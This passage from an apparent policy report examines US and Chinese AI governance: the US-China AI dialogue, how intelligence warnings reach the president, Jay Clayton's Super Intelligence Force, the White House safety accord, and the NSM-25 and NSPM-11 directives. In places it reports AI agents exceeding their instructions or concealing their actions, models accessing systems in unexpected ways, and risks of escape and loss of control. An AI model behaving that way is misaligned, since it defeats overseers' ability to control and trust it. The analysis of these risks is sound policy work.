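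The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026) in The Express Tribune. Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so the term doesn't show that either government expects machines far beyond human ability.

It is unclear whether the follow-up took place. On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quoted Bessent as saying that the work had begun with the establishment of the dialogue. He said the countries were still setting up the incident channel. He expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command". Sputnik did not report him saying that the November round had happened,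 but it could still have taken place in the nearly three weeks left in the month.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that before the channel could work, both governments would have to make companies report serious incidents and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most that US-China relations would allow.

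### Would China stop if the United States did?

Translation complicates any answer because two key Chinese terms are ambiguous. *Anquan* means both safety and security, so the title of Chen's September article could refer to a barrier against unsafe AI or against foreign enemies. *Shikong* is the usual word for loss of control, but *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University, finds that Chinese writing has no established definition of it for AI. In general use it can mean that something stops working as people intend, as when a lift breaks down, or that people lose the ability to manage it.

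Chinese officials, like Western agencies, approve texts for publication with a purpose in mind. When the ministry and the *Qiushi* website describe AI overstepping its limits, they use American systems as examples, much as the American threat assessment focuses on dangers abroad. The ministry can use such warnings to teach the public to be careful and to embarrass a rival, and still believe what it says.

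One reading is that China shares the concern and might hold back if the United States did. The academy's tests support this reading, because a government that wanted only a talking point would not need to reproduce the results. State media's willingness to publish people who want caution also supports it. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) includes an interview in which Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argued that safety should come first, with a note that his views weren't necessarily the newspaper's. If this reading is right, q could be well below the 80 percent in the earlier example, provided China could check that the Americans had stopped.

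The other reading is that safety language serves control at home and diplomacy abroad. Wang (2026) argues in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* that the Party builds its control of information into Chinese models and promotes global rules that put sovereignty and state control first. When Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slower pace in an essay that September, the Global Times dismissed it as a "Cold War script", according to UDN's *陸官方稱 美加劇AI科技失衡*. On this reading, q is high, and China would welcome an American pause and use it to catch up, which McGuire says Chinese leaders already believe they can do.

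The second reading is probably right about much of what Chen writes, but a party that wants to control everything also has a strong reason of its own to fear AI that nobody controls. Amodei had called a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger to the world, so Beijing's hostility to his plan is weak evidence of how it would respond to an offer that treated both countries alike. Its response would also depend on whether it could get enough chips to continue.

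China has so far acted only while the United States was speeding up, so the largest gap in the evidence is how it would act if the United States stopped. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), a commentary on NSPM-11, the US memorandum of June 2026 on AI in national security, predicts that one country's faster military use of AI will make others try to catch up. Chinese investment under those conditions fits both readings almost equally well. A binding limit on what Chinese laboratories may train, or a prompt report to Washington about an accident in one of them, would be much better evidence of restraint, because Beijing would have to give something up to do either.

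## How intelligence reaches the people who decide

A president's beliefs about Chinese restraint, or about the danger of American AI models, depend partly on what the intelligence agencies tell him. Their warnings pass through several offices before they reach him, and people in each can soften, delay or drop them. An agency can therefore understand a risk that its government never acts on, even if no leader has decided to accept that risk.

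### From the analyst to the president

Suppose an analyst at the NSA concludes that a frontier model may soon be able to escape its operators' control. She writes a report, and her managers review it and send it to officials who follow the subject. If several agencies have something to add, the National Intelligence Council may write a joint assessment. The council is a group of analysts inside ODNI who combine the views of the 18 intelligence organisations. The most urgent findings can go into the President's Daily Brief, a classified summary that ODNI prepares for the president and a few senior officials.

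Congress gets reports and briefings of its own. Section 502 of the National Security Act of 1947 requires the DNI and the head of every agency involved in intelligence to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Additional Prehearing Questions for John Dever* (2025). An analyst's worry about an American company's model isn't obviously an intelligence activity, so the agencies may have some discretion over whether to report it.

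| Stage | How a warning about AI can get lost |
|---|---|
| Agency report | The analyst or a manager leaves out an unwelcome conclusion |
| Joint assessment | Nobody commissions one, or the agency that knows most doesn't help write it |
| Daily brief | Editors give the space to a war or a terrorist plot |
| Briefing to Congress | The DNI's office postpones or cancels it |
| Decision | The president doesn't read the warning, doesn't believe it or trusts someone else more |

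Directors of national intelligence promise that intelligence will reach the people who decide. In her written answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Additional Prehearing Questions for Tulsi Gabbard* (2025), Gabbard committed to providing unbiased intelligence drawn from all the agencies. In *Statement of Jay Clayton* (2026), Clayton told senators that the president, military leaders and Congress must get intelligence in a "timely, objective, and independent" manner. His statement didn't mention AI.

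A warning can also bypass the intelligence system entirely. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes how Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took his worries about what Anthropic's Mythos model could do to the financial sector to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, who had rarely dealt with AI policy. She was receptive, and then helped reopen contact between the White House and Anthropic. Bessent had a narrow concern and the standing to raise it in person, advantages that an NSA analyst worried about loss of control would lack.

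### How the route has worked since 2025

In the autumn of 2026, Reuters reported that parts of this system had broken down during Trump's second term. The article, which The Straits Times ran as *‘Little lily pads’*, cited eight current and former officials and people briefed on the matter. The CIA stopped co-writing the council's joint assessments in 2025, during a feud with Gabbard's office, and had not resumed when Reuters published. The council had relied heavily on the CIA for subjects such as Iran and Russia. The council had also lost staff, and its work had slowed. Five officials said none of its assessments had focused on the war in Iran.

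The agencies dispute some of this. A CIA spokesperson said the agency "participates fully" in both the daily brief and the council's process, and an ODNI official said the number of assessments was close to "historic trendlines". The accounts may be partly compatible, because Reuters also found that the CIA still shared intelligence with the council and worked with it on some reports.

Analysis of AI suffers when agencies stop writing assessments together. An agency that follows Chinese laboratories and one that studies software flaws each have part of the information, and a joint assessment forces them to compare notes and record where they disagree. Morgan Muir, a deputy director of national intelligence under President Biden, warned in the same article that "everybody can pick their own lily pad to listen to". An official who already wants an AI race could listen only to the agency that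 talks most about China.

Congress lost information too. Lawmakers and their staff briefly stopped getting reports from Gabbard's office after the US military intervention in Iran in June 2025, and again after American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. Her team had accused lawmakers of leaking. In 2025 her office also stopped briefing Congress on election threats, but Clayton has since resumed those briefings.

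The Straits Times reported that, according to two former officials and one current official, some analysts now avoid writing assessments that contradict the White House's views because they fear retaliation. The officials did not say which topics the analysts were avoiding, so their claim is not evidence that anyone has suppressed a warning about AI. The White House did not respond to Reuters.

Even so, when analysts hold back in this way, a president can learn less from their silence. Suppose, using invented figures, that he thinks there is an even chance his analysts see a grave danger in AI. If those who see one report it 80 percent of the time, and never raise a false alarm, silence should lower his estimate from 50 to about 17 percent. If fear cuts their reporting to 20 percent, silence should lower it only to about 44 percent. A president who doesn't know his analysts are afraid will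 lower his estimate to 17 percent instead of 44, and feel much safer than he should.

Such a president would not be tolerating the risk, but he would bear some blame if he had caused the fear himself. Julia Curlee, a former CIA analyst, told Reuters that Trump "treats unwelcome information as disloyalty". She has reason to be hostile, since she lost her job on his National Security Council in 2025 (she says because she is transgender). Most of the other sources are anonymous, but their account fits the fact that the public threat assessment stopped covering disinformation after the administration began opposing work on it.

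### The Super Intelligence Force

Intelligence agencies should now have an unusually direct route to the president on AI. On 4 October 2026, Trump made the Director of National Intelligence his "AI czar" and head of a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which answers to Trump and Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence* (2026).

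The name follows Trump's usual term for AI. ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan* explains that he signed an order in September telling departments to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in most documents. The term therefore now covers even simple AI tools, such as a clerk's spreadsheet assistant.

Clayton has three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Bessent as members. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, citing the Wall Street Journal, adds Wiles and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. The venture capitalist David Sacks and the former Secretary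 of State Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government. Clayton is the only intelligence chief these reports name as a member.

The charter, as the Journal described it, gives the group 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government's role should be. That puts the deadline at about 1 February 2027, counting from the announcement, although the work can be extended or handed to an agency. The group must review how companies and agencies report hacks, breaches and other incidents, and suggest how the government could respond better under its existing powers. It must also prevent overregulation. Officials told the Journal that industry would remain the main manager of the risks.

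Under these terms, the group may recommend only better use of existing powers on incidents, so it has little reason to ask whether the government needs the power to stop a dangerous training run. It could still conclude that existing law is inadequate when it considers the wider federal role, but the charter discourages that conclusion.

The visible work of Clayton's task force has been modest so far. Gold (2026) reported in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* on 19 October that it was concentrating on how to use current law to make AI companies behave responsibly. The Justice Department has set up its own task force to deal with Clayton's, under a memorandum of 13 October. According to the National Law Review, the Justice Department task force's declared purpose is to protect American leadership in AI from misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. The memorandum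 therefore lists threats from people who use AI, but none from AI systems that disobey.

Some of the clearest warnings have gone the other way, from Congress to the intelligence chief. On 17 November, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Michael Rounds, a Republican, wrote to Clayton (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026). Banks had reported AI agents getting into customers' accounts without authorisation, and sometimes could not tell whether the customer had sent the agent. The senators warned that agents used to repair software could exceed their instructions or conceal what they had done. They asked for a national plan with named agencies, milestones and funding, and said that a coordinated strategy was "missing". They cited press reports, banks and a company's security test, so their letter is not evidence that Congress had learned anything alarming from secret briefings.

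The task force had published no report by 3 December, when its members met companies that had signed a White House agreement on AI safety. The White House statement about that meeting mentioned one government judgement, on cryptography, which held that recent discoveries by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Somebody in government had evidently studied the question, but outsiders can't tell whether the agencies wrote the assessment or how confident the assessors were. The assessment also does not address loss of control.

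### The White House accord

The agreement discussed that day dates from 29 September 2026, when Trump hosted AI executives at the White House. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* names the companies as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They agreed to set up strong internal controls and teams to run them, work with outside auditors, and appoint independent board committees to oversee the teams. The agreement is voluntary, but iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that Trump called it morally binding. The White House has considered giving it legal force.

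At the December meeting, the companies accepted deadlines for these promises. By 31 December they are to have a team and an external auditor in place and announce how they will monitor their models' alignment. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their controls, and they will aim to have the board committees review compliance by then. According to CNA, the White House said the controls should ensure models don't "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways".

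That phrase is better evidence of official awareness than most of what American agencies have published. It describes a model that goes where nobody sent it, which can happen without any hostile person involved and had already happened at OpenAI and Anthropic. But it doesn't mention catastrophe, and the remedy depends on companies that hire their own auditors and would face embarrassment, but not break any law, if they broke their promises.

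Trump plays down the danger. WBOI's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026), an NPR report, describes him as largely dismissing tech leaders' warnings, including that AI could go rogue. iDNES.cz reports that he doesn't share the fear of losing control and believes nobody can slow AI development. *Trump names intelligence chief Clayton as AI czar* reports that on the day of the accord he also said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, only days after the White House had announced a dialogue with China on the subject.

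If Trump means what he says, he doubts the danger and isn't knowingly accepting it. He may have had warnings that he hasn't mentioned. But his public remarks don't fit well with those of a leader who has considered the risk of catastrophe and accepted it, because such a leader could stay silent and would have little reason to ridicule the idea.

### Clayton's case for being first

Clayton takes the danger more seriously than Trump does, at least in his choice of words. When Trump appointed him, Clayton told the Wall Street Journal, "The risk of not being first is high." Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) quotes a longer version, in which he added that falling behind increases the "identified, and unidentified, risks", especially from adversaries, and that being first would make them easier to address.

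This is the race argument with one extra claim, that the leader is better able to control the technology. Clayton may be right if a lead gives more time for testing. But companies and governments that are ahead don't always use their lead that way. He also gave no estimate of the danger from American models.

Four days before his appointment, Clayton told CNBC that super intelligence was "a national security issue" and rejected a pause because other countries would carry on. "I don't think any American should think that that's a good strategy," he said, as WBOI reports. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* adds that he thought existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws could deal with harm from AI. He compared AI to aviation, where the government "promoted both aviation and safety at the same time", and said the Securities and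 Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator, had done the same for investment and investor protection when he was its chairman.

Aviation is a fair comparison for many AI harms, such as an agent emptying a bank account. Regulators learned to make flying safe largely by investigating crashes, and each crash left investigators alive and other aircraft intact. That method would not work for a permanent loss of control over AI, because there might be no second attempt. Product liability has a similar weakness, since a court acts after the damage and a company can pay only as much as it owns.

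### Does he know something, or is he repeating the president?

Clayton's remarks can be read to mean that the head of American intelligence has considered the danger and decided that a Chinese lead would be worse. He can see classified assessments, and he wants to go ahead even though he admits that some risks remain unidentified. But he also claims that being first reduces the danger, so his position would count as tolerating it only if he had also turned down a precaution within his power, such as mandatory testing.

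He may instead be repeating the president's position. This fits his account of the task force, in which Trump asked for a group "that was going to ensure exactly what he said", namely that America stays in the lead. Before the group that was to assess the risks existed, he had already ruled out a pause. Defense One's *Trump’s intelligence pick pressed on 2020 election* (2026) reports that at his confirmation hearing in July he repeatedly declined to say that Joe Biden had won the 2020 election. The Record's *Trump’s DNI pick grilled about election security, voter fraud* (2026) describes him as resisting firm stands on matters that could offend Trump. If he won't confirm a well-documented election result in front of senators, he is unlikely to contradict the president on a disputed forecast about AI.

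He was also in a weak position to do so. An official told Axios that Trump wanted to wind ODNI down as far as possible and leave Clayton with a smaller office that coordinates the other agencies (*Trump picks Jay Clayton for Director of National Intelligence*, 2026). But Clayton has restored the election briefings that his predecessor stopped, and an official told Reuters that he values the National Intelligence Council, which she did not use. This is some evidence that he will let inconvenient information through, although the briefings are about elections rather than AI.

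He may also simply believe the race argument, as many people without access to secrets do. He came to the job in August from a career in law and financial regulation, and he has cited no finding that isn't public. He could have given the same interviews whether or not he had read a frightening assessment, so they are almost no evidence either way about whether the agencies know of a catastrophic risk. His early rejection of a pause makes it slightly more likely that he was following a political line or a prior conviction, but he had been in office for weeks by then and may have read a great deal.

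The February report could help distinguish between these readings. If it estimates how likely American models are to escape control, notes where the agencies disagree, and still recommends speed, that would be strong evidence of informed acceptance. A report that discusses only hackers and China would fit the political reading better, though one would also expect such a report if the agencies had never made such an estimate.

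### Two jobs in one office

Clayton's supporters mostly praise his ability. Gold found that he had received "mostly positive marks" in Washington as head of the task force, and quoted a description of him as "hyper-competent and a problem-solver with good instincts". When Trump nominated him as DNI, even Mark Warner, the committee's senior Democrat, called him "very qualified", according to Axios. Townhall approves of the administration's resistance to what it calls "AI doomerism" and of a task force that confronts threats without hindering innovation. The Mint opinion piece *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind* calls his remit "a fine starting place" for a government that had been too disengaged.

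There is also a practical case for combining the jobs. If NSA analysts find that a model can break out of its test environment, Clayton can take their findings to the people who decide without waiting for a joint assessment. He can also ask the agencies for whatever the task force needs.

His critics have focused on his independence, and the second job makes that concern more serious. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, points out that the intelligence director now leads broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. The intelligence community says it doesn't recommend policy, yet its head must now do so. If the council's analysts concluded that American laboratories were a greater danger than Chinese ones, their paper would go to the official who has publicly promised that being first makes the country safer. He might pass it on unchanged, but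 the analysts would know his position before they started writing, and some are reportedly careful already.

Disagreement may also reach the task force through Sacks, one of its outside participants. WBOI reports that he has backed the warnings from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic and the idea of slowing down, though he told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" and do it themselves. As a venture capitalist with no duty to protect an agency's budget, he can argue that case directly to Clayton more easily than an analyst whose career depends on Clayton.

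## Orders and money that encourage AI development

Clayton's task force recommends policy, but two presidents have already given defence and intelligence agencies orders on AI. On 24 October 2024 Joe Biden signed the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25. Donald Trump replaced it on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Both directives bind government agencies rather than AI companies. Each provides for a classified annex, so the public can read only part of the orders.

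### What agencies must adopt

Biden told defence and intelligence agencies to buy and approve AI faster, hire specialists, share models with each other and design computing facilities that could run frontier models. He warned that the United States risked losing ground to its competitors if it did not act with "responsible speed".

NSM-25 also covered much more than the agencies' own use of AI. Biden ordered officials to speed up permits for data centres and the power plants and transmission lines that supply them. He told three departments to help bring foreign AI experts into the country, and told other departments and the intelligence community to invest public money in AI and encourage private investment. He justified this with a version of the race argument, that competitors might soon spend more on research than American companies could match without government support. His economic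 adviser, Lael Brainard, said in *Statement from National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard* (2024) that the memorandum also had implications for economic policy.

Trump's directive is mostly about using AI. He wants agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay". He gave agencies 120 days to change their purchasing rules so they could quickly adopt new models from several companies, and 90 days to plan high-security computing centres and a test range. According to *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), a White House fact sheet released with the directive, NSM-25 had burdened adoption with "ideological mandates" and left the armed forces dependent on single suppliers.

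Using an existing model to summarise intercepted messages brings its maker some revenue but doesn't make the next model arrive much sooner. Judging only by the text of the two directives, Biden did more than Trump to encourage AI development. His administration gave broad orders to speed it up, though it also wrote more about the risks. Trump has issued separate orders on data centres and other matters.

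### What they must test first

Biden put most of his safeguards in a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). It covered "high-impact" uses, such as classifying someone as a suspected terrorist. Before using AI for such a purpose, an agency had to:

- assess the expected benefits, the risks and the ways the system could fail
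- check the quality of the data behind it
- test it in realistic conditions
- have people who hadn't developed it evaluate it, where practicable
- train its operators and decide which humans were accountable for its actions

An agency was not supposed to use a system unless its benefits meaningfully outweighed the remaining risks. Each agency also needed a chief AI officer, a governance board and a yearly inventory of its high-impact uses.

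A chief AI officer could waive a requirement for up to a year, and renew the waiver, if meeting it would seriously obstruct critical operations or damage national security. The officer had to give written reasons and report the waiver to the president's national security adviser within three days. Agencies had to publish the number of waivers each year.

These waivers would help show whether governments tolerate the risks of AI, because each one records an official's decision to go without a specific precaution. Most would probably concern ordinary software, so the number of waivers alone would show little. Agencies had until 22 April 2025, three months after Trump took office, to start following the rules.

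Trump's White House then repealed NSM-25 "and associated guidance". NSPM-11 still requires "rigorous" testing, and Trump gave the NSA's director and the DNI until 3 October 2026 to submit standard methods. But it has no list of steps that an agency must complete before using a system, and no independent reviewer or governance board. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) points out that the directive keeps human accountability but drops the layers of review, on the assumption that agencies can pursue speed and safety at the same time, without finishing each check before starting the next step.

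NSPM-11 requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy, a rule widely read as a response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. An agency can keep using such a company for up to a year if it justifies a waiver. Under Biden, the waivers officials had to justify were for skipping safety checks.

| | NSM-25 and its framework (2024) | NSPM-11 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
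| Adoption | Faster buying and approval, "with appropriate safeguards" | Frontier models "without delay", from several suppliers |
| Checks before use | Listed steps for high-impact uses, with independent review where practicable | Testing required, with the methods left to later guidance |
| Barred uses | Nine, including removing humans from nuclear decisions | Censorship, ideological bias, and unlawful or unauthorised surveillance |
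| Waivers | To skip a safety requirement | To keep a company that breaks the policy |
| Human control | Human oversight of high-impact uses | All adopted AI must be "steerable" and "controllable" |
| Companies' new models | Voluntary government tests before release | Help in protecting them from theft; Trump covers testing in a separate order |

Former officials and civil liberties groups disagree about how much Trump's national security AI memo changed. Jack Shanahan, the first head of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, did not see a dramatic break, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis by Nguyen and Michael Horowitz, found "more continuity than change". Horowitz's judgement carries some weight because he helped write the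 Biden-era policies and had no obvious reason to play down their repeal.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center objects that the new directive drops the old framework's bans and minimum practices without replacing them (*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI*, 2026). But Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, welcomes the directive as a modernisation (Rocco, *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*).

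Horowitz and EPIC can both be right, since Trump kept most of the principles but removed the procedures that made agencies follow them. He also ordered a new governance policy by 3 September 2026, which could restore some of those procedures. Pentagon rules that took effect on 8 September also require developers to treat AI-written code as unverified and a human to approve AI's changes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Shanahan supports moving faster, but he warned that "speed without proper test and evaluation is a catastrophe waiting to happen."

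### Which uses are barred

Six of the nine bans in Biden's framework protected people's rights. Agencies could not, for example, use AI to track people solely for exercising their constitutional rights, or let it make the final decision on someone's immigration status. Two more dealt with errors. Agencies could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before an attack without rigorous testing and trained supervisors, or circulate intelligence reports based solely on AI without warning readers. The ninth forbade removing humans from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

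Only the framework's nuclear ban directly addressed a catastrophic danger. Trump's directive, NSPM-11, doesn't repeat it, so agency lawyers can no longer cite it. The omission doesn't authorise AI to launch nuclear weapons. Biden's understanding with Xi on human control of those weapons was separate from NSM-25, and Trump's directive requires adherence to the president's chain of command.

Both presidents left autonomous weapons to a Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, which requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Trump ordered an update by 3 September 2026. Shanahan thought 90 days was enough for modest changes but not for a proper overhaul. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) noted that people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The update could matter more than anything in NSPM-11, because the directive governs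 the systems that can kill people without further instructions.

### What the directives say about losing control

In NSM-25, Biden's White House wrote that AI could cause harm "even without malicious intent" and defined AI safety to include accidents and unintended behaviour. It told the US AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department, to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before release. The tests were to cover whether a model could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" and whether it could automate the development of other models able to do so. The institute had to report its safety test results to the president at least once a year, starting by 21 July 2025, when Trump was already in office.

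The framework's list of high-impact uses also includes malicious software that lets AI rewrite code without human oversight in ways that risk unintended operation, or spread on its own. So the drafters had considered that an American agency might release AI software that could behave in ways nobody planned. They did not ban this, and an agency could do it after completing the checks or obtaining a waiver.

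That is stronger evidence that officials knowingly accept a risk than any of the public speeches. But the risk is that a cyber weapon gets out of control, so it doesn't show that they would accept the loss of all human control over AI. The drafters also required precautions, so they weren't simply tolerating the risk.

Trump's directive doesn't mention AI that escapes control, but it requires agencies to ensure that all the AI they adopt is controllable. White House officials define controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", and steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. Their definition of steerability is close to what AI researchers mean by alignment. An agency that applied these definitions strictly might have to reject some frontier models, because nobody can yet shape a model's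 internal behaviour reliably. A lenient agency could call a model controllable because it has an off switch and a log of its actions.

Another clause, which could make AI harder to control, requires agencies to ensure that companies cannot disable or modify an AI system without government approval if the armed forces depend on it. This protects the military from a supplier switching off a system in the middle of a battle. However, a developer is often the first to find a dangerous fault in its own model, and the problem could spread while it waited for permission to correct the model or shut it down. The risk depends on how quickly the agency answers and whether it can stop the system itself.

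NSPM-11 is weak evidence that Trump's officials have considered the risk of a catastrophe and accepted it. Most of the reviews they abolished concerned agencies' own mistakes and abuses rather than the training of superintelligence. The officials could have abolished them because they thought the risk was worth taking, or as red tape, without ever having thought about loss of control.

### Other ways of encouraging AI

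The Trump administration published its general AI programme, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, in July 2025. Its three pillars are faster innovation, AI infrastructure and international diplomacy. *America's AI Action Plan* describes a race whose winner will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. It recommends more than 90 actions, which need later orders, laws and budgets to take effect.

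Trump signed one such order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, on the day the plan appeared. It shortens environmental reviews for very large projects and opens federal land to them. It also cancelled an order Biden had issued in January 2025 to lease federal sites to AI companies. Both presidents gave security and prosperity as reasons for their orders.

The Trump administration has also tried to limit state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Trump tried again that December with the order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which set up a Justice Department team to challenge state laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. He argued that differing state rules would slow American companies in a race with adversaries. In March 2026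 he proposed a national legislative framework for AI, which only Congress can turn into law.

| Lever | How it affects AI development | Stated motive |
|---|---|---|
| Defence and intelligence contracts | Give AI companies revenue and a reason to adapt models for secret networks | Security |
| Chip export controls | Slow foreign rivals | Security |
| Permits, land and power for data centres | Shorten delays | Both |
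| Grants for chip factories under the CHIPS Act of 2022 | Lower the cost of making chips in the United States | Both |
| AI Action Plan | Sets priorities for agencies and recommends further measures | Both |
| Attempts to override state AI laws | Reduce legal costs and limits on companies | Both |

Export controls are hard to classify as encouragement. When the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, it slowed AI development there and perhaps reduced it somewhat worldwide. American companies may have gained access to chips that Chinese customers would have bought, but American chipmakers lost sales. The policy makes sense if officials want the United States to lead in AI, but it doesn't suggest that they want as much AI as possible everywhere.

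Trump loosened the controls in December 2025, when he said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25 percent of the revenue. The H200 is more powerful than the chips Nvidia could previously export there. Trump cited American jobs and taxpayers' interests and said the sales would protect national security. A government that cared only about winning a race to superintelligence would probably not sell its rival faster chips, so the decision suggests that commercial interests sometimes outweigh the race argument, even among people who make it loudly.

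The government also gives companies help other than money. NSPM-11 directs agencies to work with willing companies on vetting staff, testing models for weaknesses and securing data centres. GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes protection from foreign theft as one of the memo's main aims. Such help saves companies money, but it also keeps dangerous models away from hostile states, so people who fear AI could support it as readily as people who want to race to build it.

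### Public money beside private spending

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, for a total of at most $800 million. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House fact sheet, which doesn't list prices.

Private companies spend far more. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77 percent from $410 billion the year before (Tom's Hardware, 2026: *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*).

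| Public money | Amount | Equivalent in the four companies' planned 2026 spending |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon contracts with four AI companies, 2025 (maximum) | $0.8 billion | About 10 hours |
| Pentagon request for autonomous systems, fiscal 2026 | $13.4 billion | About 7 days |
| CHIPS Act grants for factories, over several years | $39 billion | About 20 days |

The comparison is rough. The four companies' figure includes warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud computing as well as AI, and it leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Most of the Pentagon's $13.4 billion was for drones and uncrewed vessels, and much of the CHIPS Act money goes to factories that make chips for cars, phones and weapons. Classified budgets could add substantially to the public side, but secret spending on AI would have to reach $72.5 billion a year to match even a tenth of the companies' plans, and that much would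 be very hard to hide.

Trump requested $1.5 trillion for defence in fiscal 2027, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. The request covers ships, salaries and everything else the armed forces need, so it doesn't measure support for AI, though it means the US government could afford a much larger AI programme if it wanted one.

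Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, says the government is a major buyer of technology that private companies designed and that it can neither copy nor easily give up. He sees NSPM-11 as an attempt to gain some influence from that weak position through contracts, tests and a choice of suppliers. He also expects purchases by governments and other organisations over the next three years to determine which companies operate at scale. If he is right, the security agencies have more influence over which companies build frontier models than over whether the models are built.

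### Removing obstacles and causing development

Spending alone is a poor measure of how much a government encourages AI, because a permit costs the government almost nothing and can still speed up a project. Suppose a company plans a $10 billion data centre and expects a federal review to delay it from 2028 to 2029. If Trump's order removes the delay, the centre can open a year earlier without the government paying for any of it. But if the centre's gas turbines won't arrive until 2029, the faster permit won't make it open any sooner.

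The White House says Trump "has driven historic private-sector investment commitments" in AI. In January 2025, OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate with Trump at the White House, a plan to invest up to $500 billion of private money in data centres. Builders had begun work on its first site, in Abilene, Texas, the previous year, so Trump can't have caused the project. His support may have made later sites easier to finance or faster to approve.

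The American government seems to encourage commercial frontier models mostly by removing obstacles for companies that already want to build them. These companies expect to sell their models to hundreds of millions of people and businesses, and each fears falling behind the others. If the Pentagon cancelled its AI contracts, they would lose some revenue and prestige but would almost certainly keep training larger models.

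Military autonomy is different because the armed forces are the main customer, and businesses don't need autonomous combat vehicles. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The Army's first instructions call for autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and supply boats by fiscal 2028. Most of these weapons would not exist without government money. Congress still has a say, and Defense Daily reported in December that the head of the House Armed Services Committee had signalled resistance to the new command.

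In the near term, autonomous weapons are more likely to cause the military accidents that Richard Danzig warned about than a takeover by superintelligence. They could still add to the risk of a takeover by giving AI more direct control over weapons. A government can be the main reason autonomous weapons are built and still have only a modest influence on how fast frontier models improve.

The attempts to override state laws may matter more than any contract. If a large state required independent tests before a company could release a frontier model, companies would probably apply them everywhere, which could slow development more than the Pentagon's contracts speed it up. A government that blocks such a law encourages AI without spending anything. Blocking the law also comes closer to tolerating the risk than awarding contracts does, because it opposes a precaution that a state was willing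 to take. But officials would be tolerating a risk of catastrophe only if they believed the tests would reduce it. Trump's stated objections are that state rules are costly, inconsistent and sometimes ideological.

### Security money for AI safety

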